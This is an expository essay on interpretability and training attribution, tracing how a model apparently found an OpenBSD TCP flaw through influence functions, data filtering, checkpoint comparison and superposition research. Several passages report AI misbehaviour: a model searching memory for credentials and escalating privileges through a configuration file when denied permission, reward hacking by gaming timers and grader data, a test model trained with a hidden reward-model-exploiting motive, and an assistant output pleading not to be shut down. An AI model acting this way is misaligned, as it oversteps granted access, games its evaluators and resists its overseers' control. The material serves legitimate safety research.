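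The verbalizer is a copy of a capable model, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could also draw conclusions that go beyond what the activations contain. Suppose the activations represent only "TCP code that compares byte numbers". The verbalizer might draw on security knowledge to add that such comparisons can overflow, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the original model had detected the danger. Running the verbalizer on the repaired function would be a useful control. If it described the same danger there, the description would do little to explain the finding.

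A description that doesn't mention the flaw is weak evidence too, because it covers only one layer. In a test described below, descriptions from a layer just before the middle of a model revealed a hidden motive, while those from a layer two-thirds of the way through did not mention it.

The method also takes too much computation to use on whole runs. At 500 tokens per description, covering 30,000 tokens at one layer would require 15 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. A 300-token function would require only 150,000 tokens, so the method is practical for a passage researchers have already singled out. It can show what the model represents there but not how the model computed it. For the rigged calculator, the researchers used the descriptions to form a hypothesis and then tested it with an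 attribution graph.

### Letting AI agents do the reading

If human reading time is the main obstacle, AI agents could take over some of the work. When Ameisen and colleagues published their method in 2025, they generally found human labels for features more reliable than automatic ones, and they found no automatic way of grouping features that worked for everything they wanted to show. Models have improved a lot since then, and plain-language descriptions are easier for an agent to search and summarise than a graph.

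Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of this. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The motive was to get high scores from a reward model, a program that rates answers during training, by exploiting its known biases. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover this motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read descriptions of the Haiku model's activations, and in less than 3% when it couldn't, even with other interpretability tools.

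So agents can get useful evidence from a model's internals, but this one still failed more than 85% of the time. It also had many chances to notice the hidden motive, which influenced the model in many conversations, while a model's recognition of one flaw might be visible on only a few tokens. The test used written descriptions, so it doesn't show how well agents would read attribution graphs.

An agent that reads graphs quickly could greatly change the earlier estimate. If we assume it needs one minute per graph, one agent would take about 167 hours to read 10,000 graphs, and a hundred working in parallel would take less than two. The harder problem is that an agent might produce a convincing explanation for every graph, including the three-quarters or so that don't yield a satisfying one. Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions.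 Agents should have to do the same, and predict what will happen when someone suppresses a feature or repairs the code. These experiments can run automatically, so they could filter out many of the false explanations.

### What Anthropic found inside Mythos Preview

Anthropic examined the internals of early versions of Mythos Preview before it announced the model in April 2026. According to the system card, the company used sparse autoencoder features, plain-language descriptions, and steering (adding a chosen pattern to the activations to see how the model's behaviour changes). The analysis covered misconduct and whether the model recognised that it was being tested, but not how it finds vulnerabilities.

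Trying to identify a "vulnerability feature" by turning it up can mislead. In one run, the model had to sign a piece of work but lacked the credentials, and it began to search the computer's memory for them. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. The model searched less often both when researchers strengthened this feature and when they weakened it, but for different reasons. Strengthening it made the model refuse to continue more often, while weakening it made the model go about the task in an ordinary way.

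A researcher who measured only the searches would have seen opposite changes produce the same result. This could also happen in a vulnerability search. If strengthening a feature made the model report fewer flaws, the feature might have nothing to do with recognising them, or it might represent danger so strongly that the model refused to continue. Researchers would have to read what the model did, not just count its reports, to tell these apart.

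The case closest to a vulnerability finding came from a run in which the model lacked permission to edit certain files. After a long search for a workaround, it found that code it inserted into a configuration file would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have. Features for backdoors, vulnerabilities and malware were active as it wrote the plan, and the descriptions, which included the phrase "This is the EXPLOIT CHAIN!", suggested growing excitement.

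The features and the descriptions both indicate that the model represented its idea as a security weakness. However, these readings come from when the model was writing its plan, and the approach was already described as "sneaky" in the text by then. They don't show which earlier features led the model from an ordinary configuration file to the idea of misusing it. To find those features, researchers would have to trace what influenced the tokens just before the idea appeared, then test whether suppressing the features they found made the model overlook the weakness.

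## Can the ability be traced back to training?

A complete account of how Mythos Preview recognised the OpenBSD flaw would not explain how the model acquired that skill. Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model to find vulnerabilities, so the skill presumably came from training for other purposes. Researchers can investigate this by estimating how much individual training documents affected an output, comparing saved versions of a model from different stages of training, or retraining a model without certain data and measuring what abilities it loses. Retraining gives the strongest evidence but usually requires the most computation.

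### Where the ability could have come from

The simplest possible source of the ability is general skill at code. To find a flaw, a model has to follow a value through a program and work out what happens in unusual cases, and it needs the same skill to fix ordinary bugs. If this is the main source, vulnerability finding should improve in step with programming, and removing text about security from the training data should do little harm. The two skills seem to overlap. *SecureVibe* (2026) describes training models to write more secure code, which also raised their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary software repairs. Some of the useful training may not involve code. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), language models trained first on abstract sequences generated by algorithms got more out of their later training on ordinary text.

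The ability may also come from the large public record of flaws and fixes. *MiST* (2026), which describes extra security training for language models, draws on advisories, severity ratings, lists of affected products, and vulnerable or patched code. Such material makes up a small share of the web. *RedSage* (2026) filtered a collection of about 15 trillion tokens for security content and produced a mixed corpus of 46.8 billion tokens, so the security text it kept was at most about 0.3% of the original. If this record is the main source, a model should do best on the kinds of flaws that people have often written about, and a model trained without the record should be much worse at finding flaws.

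However, published accounts usually leave out the search for the flaw. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) says that the internet lacks records of "the 15 failed payloads before the one that worked". The paper is not a neutral source, because it argues for specialised security models and presents two of its own, but the claim is plausible. An advisory describes a flaw that someone has already found, so it may teach a model more about recognising flaws than about looking for them.

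Reinforcement learning could supply the missing practice, and some developers apply it directly to vulnerabilities. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gave a model a software project and a description of a known bug, and had it construct an input that triggered the bug. Because complex programs can crash in dozens of other ways, the scoring checked both the type of error and the function in which the crash occurred. Tens of thousands of confirmed cases were available from OSS-Fuzz, a public project that tests open-source software. *CyberFactory* (2026) similarly turns published vulnerabilities into tasks and uses them to teach a model a set procedure for analysing code. Deliberate practice clearly explains part of the ability of models like these.

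For Mythos Preview, the relevant practice would have to come mostly from ordinary coding tasks, and training on these doesn't reliably produce security skill. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares models that share a starting point but had different later training. It tests them on capture-the-flag contests, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Training aimed at coding made some models clearly better at these contests and others substantially worse, depending on whether the training data taught the kind of security reasoning the contests required.

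### Learning from faulty tasks

*From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, by uberdavid, proposes a more specific theory about reinforcement learning. Coding tasks and the programs that score them contain mistakes, and a model can sometimes get a high score by exploiting one instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Over many tasks, the model would learn to look for assumptions by a system's designers that it can violate. OpenBSD's programmers assumed that the last hole in the list always exists, and the flaw lies in the one case where it doesn't.

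uberdavid takes examples from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. In one task, the model noticed that the scoring procedure called a certain function before it started the clock, so it moved the work into that function. In another, it found the data that the grader would use to test its forecasts and trained a forecasting model on them. Both required it to understand the whole system around the task. A third example fits less well. The model ran 160 more experiments, mostly repeating the same code in the hope of a lucky measurement, which shows persistence more than insight.

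These cases show that the model can exploit faulty tasks, but not that doing so taught it to find vulnerabilities. A model that already analyses programs well would be good at both. uberdavid calls the theory informed speculation and notes that Anthropic has not confirmed how it trained the model.

A developer could test the theory by training two copies of a model from the same starting point on the same tasks, but with the known mistakes in the tasks repaired for one copy. If uberdavid is right, the copy that practised on the faulty tasks should find more vulnerabilities in unrelated software, even if both copies are equally good at ordinary programming.

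### What an unknown flaw rules out

The OpenBSD flaw was previously unknown, so Mythos Preview could not have recalled it from training, but it could have recalled similar flaws. It may also have read the flawed code, which had been public since 1998. Check Point's 2019 study discusses the same part of OpenBSD. Standards and textbooks explain that TCP's byte numbers wrap around, and many public bug fixes add a missing check on one end of a range.

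A model may find a vulnerability through recall, original reasoning, or something in between. At one extreme, it matches the code to almost the same mistake in another program it saw during training. At the other, it combines general knowledge about ranges, lists and arithmetic in a way that no single document suggested.

The three steps that lead to the OpenBSD flaw may also have different origins. Missing checks and missing list entries are common errors that will have appeared in many programs in the training data. A comparison that fails because numbers wrap around is rarer, and it is the step that Claude Opus 4.6 usually missed in Semgrep's test. If any part of the finding depends on a few training documents, it is probably this one.

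### How much did one document matter?

Researchers could measure what one document contributed by removing it, training the model again and comparing the two versions, but doing this for millions of documents would be too expensive. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining, by calculating approximately how an output would change if one training example had counted slightly more.

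The output needs a numerical measure. For a vulnerability finding, this could be f, the logarithm of the probability that the model writes "nothing checks the start of the range" after reading the code. The influence of a training document z is then

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the network's weights and L(z, θ) is the model's loss on z, which is high when the model predicts the document badly. The symbol ∇ means a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how fast a quantity changes as that weight increases. H, called the Hessian, describes how the average loss on all the training data curves around the current weights.

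The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of L shows how each weight affects the loss on the document, and the minus sign reverses it, so the weights move to make the document more probable. Multiplying by the inverse of H accounts for the rest of the training data, so a weight hardly moves if moving it would sharply raise the loss on that data. The gradient of f then converts the movement of the weights into a change in the output.

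A model with two weights shows why H matters. Suppose the weights don't interact, the training set has 1,000 documents, and increasing either weight by 1 raises f by 2. Document A pulls on the first weight and document B pulls equally hard on the second, but the other documents hold the second weight in place ten times as firmly.

| | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the document's loss | −3 | −3 |
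| Curvature of the average loss (from H) | 1 | 10 |
| Movement of the weight | 3 | 0.3 |
| Influence on f | 6 | 0.6 |
| Effect of one extra copy (influence ÷ 1,000) | 0.006 | 0.0006 |

An extra copy of A would raise a probability of 10% to about 10.06%. If we compared only the gradients and ignored H, the two documents would seem equally important.

Real models require several approximations. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 35 billion weights would have a Hessian with about 10²¹ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) replaces the Hessian with a much more compact estimate that treats the layers as independent. It also calculates influence only through the neurons' weights and treats the attention heads as fixed.

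The formula also assumes that training has found the single best set of weights, which isn't true for large networks. Grosse and colleagues therefore estimate instead how the model would change in response to a training document if it also had to stay close to its current weights and outputs. They checked their estimates against this quantity rather than against actual retraining.

The method still takes a lot of computation because it needs a gradient for every document it considers. Searching the whole training set for the causes of a single output would take about as much computation as the original pretraining. One shortcut is to consider only documents that share distinctive words with the output. For the OpenBSD flaw, this would find texts about TCP but could miss a file from an unrelated program that taught the model to compare both ends of a range. Another is to calculate each document's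 gradient once and use it for dozens of outputs, but researchers can still search only part of the training set.

### What influence estimates have found

Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, applied the method to four models with 810 million to 52 billion weights. Most outputs depended on more than a handful of documents. In the 22-billion-weight model, the most influential 1% of the passages they examined accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. For each of the eight outputs they plotted for the largest model, adding one more copy of any single passage they examined would raise the logarithm of the output's probability by less than 1.

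Larger models also drew on more abstractly related text. One output was an AI assistant's request not to be shut down. The most influential passages for the smallest model merely shared phrases with it, such as "continue existing", while the top passage for the largest model was a scene from a novel in which a computer called Hal pleads with its human crew to stay. If this pattern holds for code, a large model could have learned to spot the OpenBSD flaw partly from programs that look nothing like OpenBSD.

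Grosse and colleagues found that a passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the output. A model that reads code and then names a flaw might therefore learn more from texts that show the code first than from advisories that name the flaw and then quote the code, although their experiments did not test this.

The closest study to this question is about simple mathematics. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) examined two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by how much each one influenced the model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions asked for two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or the solution of a linear equation.

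For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions, this happened twice with the smaller model and never with the larger, even though some answers to individual steps appeared elsewhere in the 5 million documents. Documents that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others, and many of them explained how to calculate a slope or did so in code. With the larger model, at least one such document was in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions.

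Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures, such as how to calculate a slope, rather than looking up answers. This gives some support to the idea that a model can find a new flaw by applying a general method. But documents that influenced one type of reasoning question mostly did not influence other types. If security works the same way, "finding vulnerabilities" may be many separate skills, and a document that helped a model find missing range checks might not help it find errors in login code.

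The study covered only a sample of the pretraining data and none of the later training. Ruis and colleagues say the models might rely on rare documents outside the sample, but they consider this unlikely, partly because the influential documents were so clearly relevant. The tasks were also far simpler than reading kernel code.

The same approach would work for the OpenBSD finding if someone had the necessary data. Researchers would rank training documents by their influence on the sentence that identifies the wraparound, then repeat the ranking for similar flaws in other programs. If the same documents ranked high each time, the model probably learned a procedure. The better explanation would be the flaw's close resemblance to a known bug if the top documents all described one that was nearly identical.

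Researchers disagree about how far to trust the rankings. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the method performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame the approximations, training that has not clearly settled, and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily produce a corresponding change in its behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers removed data or gave it more weight. But when Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential documents from a smaller set used for later training and trained the 7-billion-weight model on the rest, its accuracy fell more than when they removed documents at random. A ranking is therefore a good way to choose which documents to remove in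 an experiment, but researchers still need the experiment to measure the effect of removing them.

### When the model creates its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the training examples are the model's own attempts at a task. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes this stage as a critical gap in earlier work on attribution. Each attempt changes the weights, as a training document does, but it also changes what the model tries next, and those later attempts become training data too. If an early success at exploiting a faulty task led a model to look for more faults, much of the effect of that success would come through the later attempts.

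Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, estimate both effects. Training proceeds in rounds, and in each round the model makes a batch of attempts and then updates its weights several times. Removing one earlier attempt changes the weights by Δ, which develops through a later round as

Δⱼ = A Δⱼ₋₁ + B Δ₀

where Δⱼ is the change after update j, and Δ₀ is the change at the start of the round, when the model makes its attempts. A carries the existing change through the next update, and B adds the effect of having made different attempts.

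Liu and colleagues tested the estimates on two simulated walking robots. They removed groups of attempts, repeated two rounds of training and compared the results with their predictions. The rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for an older method that ignores later training. Leaving out B made almost no difference, but two rounds give a model little time to develop a habit. Liu and colleagues warn that the effect of later attempts may not always be small.

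They also used the method while training a language model with 2.7 billion weights to produce less toxic text. Discarding the attempts with the most harmful estimated influence made training more than three times as fast. Rough estimates can therefore be good enough to improve a batch of training data, but with correlations of around 0.2, they are too imprecise to identify the attempts that taught a model to find one particular flaw.

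### Comparing versions of the model

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training. Comparing them shows when an ability appeared, which narrows down what could have caused it. This is useful even alongside influence estimates. Grosse and colleagues expect their method for estimating influence to miss larger reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a complex circuit, because it describes small changes around the final weights.

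Researchers could estimate when the ability behind the OpenBSD finding emerged by giving the flawed function to each training checkpoint and comparing the probability it assigns to a correct diagnosis with the probability it assigns to a similarly worded wrong one. Counting successful runs could date the ability too late, because an early checkpoint may recognise the flaw before it can follow instructions or use tools.

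Researchers could then examine the features inside each checkpoint. If a feature for unchecked values was already present after pretraining, and suppressing it already made the correct diagnosis less likely, reinforcement learning probably improved the model's use of it. If the feature appeared only during reinforcement learning, that stage must have produced it. The comparison is difficult because the same concept may correspond to different activations in two checkpoints, and a transcoder trained on one may not work well on the other.

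*Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes a simpler version of such an analysis. The researchers first trained networks on sequences generated by simple algorithms, then located the structures from this training that helped with later tasks. Training on different algorithms improved different abilities.

Researchers could connect structures with data in this case because each network had at first seen only one kind of sequence. Ordinary pretraining mixes all kinds of text throughout, so a model sees almost every kind between any two checkpoints. Comparing checkpoints of a large model can separate the effects of pretraining from those of reinforcement learning, but it can barely separate the effects of security advisories from those of ordinary code in the same mixture.

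### Removing data and retraining

Developers can find out what a type of data contributes by removing it and training again. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with security data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A similar version trained without the data removal and other precautions scored 90.5%.

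The share of failures doubled, from 9.5% to 19.0%, so the removed data mattered. But the filtered model kept most of the ability and still did better than its predecessor. This looks like good evidence for general skill at code, but The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed the material from reinforcement learning and from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the later training. If the company left security text in the pretraining data, the 81.0% success rate doesn't show what a model can do without having read any.

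The News International also reports that security content and vulnerability tasks ended up in both stages, although neither stage was aimed at them. The same could have happened at other companies. A developer can therefore truthfully say that it did not set out to train this ability, even if its model was trained on such tasks.

Because Moonshot removed text and tasks together, its figures don't show which mattered more. That would take two more versions of the model.

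| | Security tasks kept | Security tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Security text kept | 90.5% | Unknown |
| Security text removed | Unknown | 81.0% |

If both missing scores were about 90%, either the text or the tasks alone would be enough, and someone who removed only one would wrongly conclude that it had no effect. If both scores were about 81%, the model would need the text and tasks together. In either case, no one could say what share of the ability came from each.

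Filtering has worked better in biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models with 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch without text relevant to biological weapons. O'Brien (2026), the study's first author, reports that the models did little better than chance on tests of knowledge relevant to these weapons, while their general knowledge was unaffected. In a similar experiment, Anthropic lowered a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering reduced the model's margin above chance by a third.

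The contrast with Moonshot's result fits Ruis and colleagues' finding that facts depend on particular documents while procedures can be learned from many. But the comparison is loose, because the biology tests asked multiple-choice questions about knowledge, Moonshot's test required a model to carry out tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is several hundred times larger than the *Deep Ignorance* models.

Filtering could affect larger models either more or less than smaller ones. In a reply to O'Brien, one reader argues that a capable enough model could work out the missing knowledge from general principles. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Rathi and Radford in which filtering hurt larger language models more than smaller ones. Their largest model had only 1.8 billion weights, so the trend may not hold for models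 that can find difficult flaws.

Deciding what counts as security data is also difficult. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted material often occurs in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents loses good data too. This is especially true of code, where a model learns something about security from a comment such as "check for overflow first" and from every correct range check. Filtering out all of this would also remove much of what a model needs to learn to program, and the experiment could no longer separate the two sources.

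Researchers also can't learn much about one finding from an average score. To apply the method to the OpenBSD flaw, they would compare how often the original and the filtered model find that flaw from the same starting point. If the rates were 2% and 0.1%, 300 runs of each would produce about six successes for the original and probably none for the filtered model. The runs would be affordable, at under $50 each, but training a second Mythos Preview would cost far more.

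### When every document contributes a little

Attribution may show that millions of documents each made a tiny contribution. If training raised the probability of the correct suspicion from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, and 10 million documents contributed equally to the logarithm of that probability, removing one of them would lower the probability by less than a millionth of its value. No list of individual documents could then explain the finding, and an accurate summary would be that it came from a lot of code and a lot of text about code.

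If influence is that widely distributed, the summary is true and informative. It rules out that the model copied the idea from a few similar bug reports, and it predicts that removing any small set of documents will make no difference.

This summary is too general to explain the OpenBSD finding, though. It applies equally to how the model writes a web page or translates a program from C to Python. It doesn't explain why the model can spot this flaw but misses others, or why another model trained on similar code misses this one.

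We can get a more specific answer by looking at groups of documents. In the imaginary case above, removing a million of the 10 million documents would lower the probability from 10% to 5%. If those documents were all network code, or all discussions of integer overflow, we would have learned something about where the ability came from. Ruis and colleagues took a step in this direction by sorting influential documents by source. Pages from the question-and-answer network StackExchange appeared at the top of the rankings for reasoning questions ten times as often as expected from their share of the data.

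For the OpenBSD flaw, it would be most useful to compare the model's diagnosis with a control output, such as a correct description of what the function does. Documents that teach a model to read C should influence both outputs about equally. Documents that influence only the diagnosis would be the ones that matter for finding the flaw. There could still be hundreds of thousands of them, but a program could sort them into types, and researchers could then remove one type at a time from a smaller training run.

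Outsiders can do very little of this tracing, because companies rarely publish their training data. The two large influence studies used models and data that belonged to Anthropic and Cohere. According to EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, none of the developers who reported filtering their data for safety had described their methods, how much they removed or how it affected the model's abilities. GPT-OSS-120b, which explained the OpenBSD flaw when given the code and a hint, has public weights but no public training set.

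With public weights, researchers can still calculate the influence of any document they choose, because the formula only estimates what would happen if the model were trained on a little more of it. They could test thousands of public bug reports this way and find the ones that would make GPT-OSS-120b more likely to recognise the flaw, but they couldn't tell whether those reports were in its training data.

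## Do shared neurons and sheer size make tracing impossible?

People who think it is impossible to trace a finding through a large model usually give three reasons, each partly true: nobody assigned jobs to the parts of the network, the same neurons represent many concepts, and the network is so large and has so many backups that removing one part at a time gives misleading results. These reasons don't by themselves show that tracing is impossible, and research from late 2026 has weakened the second.

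### Parts that nobody designed

Nobody decided what a particular neuron in Mythos Preview should do, but it may still have a particular role. Training keeps whatever arrangement of weights improves the predictions, and some of those arrangements have parts with consistent roles, like the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The lack of a plan mainly affects how researchers check their labels for what these parts do. They can't look up the right answer, so they have to test each label by changing the network.

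Hyperdimensional's essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares neural networks to steam engines, which were built before anyone knew why they worked. Scientists who studied the engines eventually developed thermodynamics. That precedent is encouraging, but thermodynamics describes the average behaviour of huge numbers of molecules rather than the motion of each one. A similar theory of neural networks might predict how often a model finds flaws without explaining how it found a particular one. The essay also quotes the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who has suggested that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

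### Three concepts in two dimensions

In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping patterns across shared neurons. For example, a network with two neurons can represent three concepts by giving each its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two.

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | 1 | 0 |
| Byte number | −0.5 | 0.87 |
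| List entry | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read how strongly a concept is present, we multiply each neuron's activation by that neuron's number in the concept's row and add the results. If the code contains only a range check, the activations are 1 and 0, so the reading is 1 for "range check" and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts. The two false readings are called interference. They do no harm here because the network can discard anything below zero.

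If the code contains both a range check and a byte number, their patterns add up to activations of 0.5 and 0.87. Each concept then reads 0.5, half its true strength. If all three concepts are present, the patterns cancel out and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works only if the concepts rarely occur together. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, then when one is present, at least one of the others is also present only about 2% of the time.

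Larger networks have far more room. Two concepts don't interfere at all if their directions are perpendicular, and a space with d dimensions has room for only d such directions. But it has room for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. For two random directions, the interference is typically about 1/√d, and the probability that it exceeds a limit ε is at most

2e^(−dε²/2)

N directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so a set in which no pair exceeds the limit must exist as long as N is at most e^(dε²/4). With d = 10,000 dimensions and a limit of ε = 0.1, that allows e²⁵, or about 72 billion directions, each within 6 degrees of being perpendicular to all the others.

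The network can't use all its concepts at once, because interference accumulates. When k concepts are active at full strength in d dimensions, the false reading for an absent concept is typically about √(k/d). In 10,000 dimensions, 100 active concepts produce false readings of about 0.1, which the network can filter out. With 2,500 active concepts, they reach about 0.5, which is hard to distinguish from a concept that is weakly present.

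Superposition makes single neurons hard to read, but it doesn't destroy the information. Later layers must still be able to use a concept, and a researcher who knew its direction could read it with the same simple arithmetic those layers use. The hard part is finding the directions, which sparse autoencoders try to do. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that teams that mapped the same model this way got different results. A feature that seemed to mean "God" could also be active on any awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

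Some directions may represent concepts the researcher doesn't have. A comment under the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a direction that tracks entropy, which might look meaningless to someone who knows little thermodynamics. Similarly, someone who had never studied the OpenBSD flaw might not recognize a direction for "these two comparisons can both be true only if the numbers wrap around".

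### The cat-and-car neuron

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated things together, had never been the right explanation for shared neurons. Cammarata had helped establish that idea. A 2020 paper by Olah, Cammarata and others drew wide attention to a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. The neuron is active on both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers took it as evidence of superposition.

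Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's face and a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that fox faces and V-shaped flames also activate it, while rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it and a dobermann's face doesn't. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

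Reinterpreting one neuron proves little, but Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* also describes experiments. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After changes to the network's design that help deep layers learn, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is evidence against the idea that networks mix unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, because the small versions should then have mixed them most.

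Cammarata explains neurons that seem to have several functions by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first detects one pattern and then comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected an arbitrary mixture of patterns.

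Other neurons only seem to respond to unrelated things. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that was mostly active on "pr", but also on strings of encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found that they also contained "pr" words.

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and for language models Cammarata counts each sign separately, as a "pole." In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, about 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

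| Model | Date | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | 1.7% of neurons | Interpretable by the project's most generous measure |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | About 70% of 500 sampled neurons | One main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | About 90% of poles | One main job |

As thezvi warns, the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. The two figures for GPT-2 XL are more useful because they describe the same network. Its neurons didn't change in the three years between them, so the increase must come from better tools, a different standard, or both.

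### How much can one meaning cover?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look like neurons with unrelated functions. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports.

A loose definition could inflate the figures. Suppose a neuron is active on unchecked lengths in C code, login pages without passwords and unlocked doors. We could count one meaning, "missing protection", or three if we sort by subject. The same choice arises with the feature that Templeton and colleagues found for both vulnerable code and pictures of people bypassing security. Someone tracing the OpenBSD finding would need the narrower meaning, because "missing protection" doesn't specify which missing check the model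 had detected.

Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on the threshold chosen, especially for weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. Counting only strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of non-arbitrary neurons closer to 97%, though this estimate comes from small samples.

A better test is whether a description predicts what the neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Another model used each description to judge whether the neuron would be active on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. The researchers also switched neurons off. Replacing strong activations with ones simulated from the descriptions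 repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Using the descriptions, an agent also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These results make it much harder to dismiss the labels as wishful thinking. Before the companion paper appeared, Chris Potts of Stanford had called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

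But random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "C code that handles network data" could pass the test without showing whether the neuron distinguishes flawed code from repaired code, which differs by only a few tokens. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions, and give the example of a Colorado neuron with a rare second function involving tornadoes.

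### What a neuron adds

An Anthropic study from November 2026 approaches the question from the other side. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. A neuron passes on a fixed list of numbers, w, multiplied by its activation, a:

contribution = a × w

Different inputs change the size and sign of the contribution but not the list itself, so a neuron can do the same thing each time it is active, even on unrelated texts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron seems to have a mixture of functions only if it is classified by its inputs rather than its output.

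Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This makes it easier to compare early neurons with much later ones.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoders, and it presents a method for tracing circuits through neurons. Researchers who use the method don't have to train a substitute such as a transcoder, and they avoid the errors a substitute introduces, which cut off many of the paths in Anthropic's graphs.

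However, reading a single neuron gives us only part of the explanation. Knowing that the John neuron added "John" doesn't tell us which John the model was representing. That information is in other neurons, and the same would be true of a neuron that added "unchecked" when Mythos Preview processed the OpenBSD function.

### Readable neurons, unreadable computation

To explain the OpenBSD finding, researchers would have to show how the network combined a range check, two comparisons and a missing list entry. Even if a neuron clearly represented each of these, they would still have to explain the connections between them and the attention heads that brought them together.

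inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons such an account might include. For each token, the researchers kept only the most strongly activated neurons, set the others to zero and checked how much worse the model became at predicting text. They allowed its loss to rise by 2.9%, the figure from Goodfire's experiment, and applied this limit to 23 open models. The table covers the four families without separate experts.

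| Family | Smallest to largest model | Increase in model size | Neurons needed per token | Increase in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion weights | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
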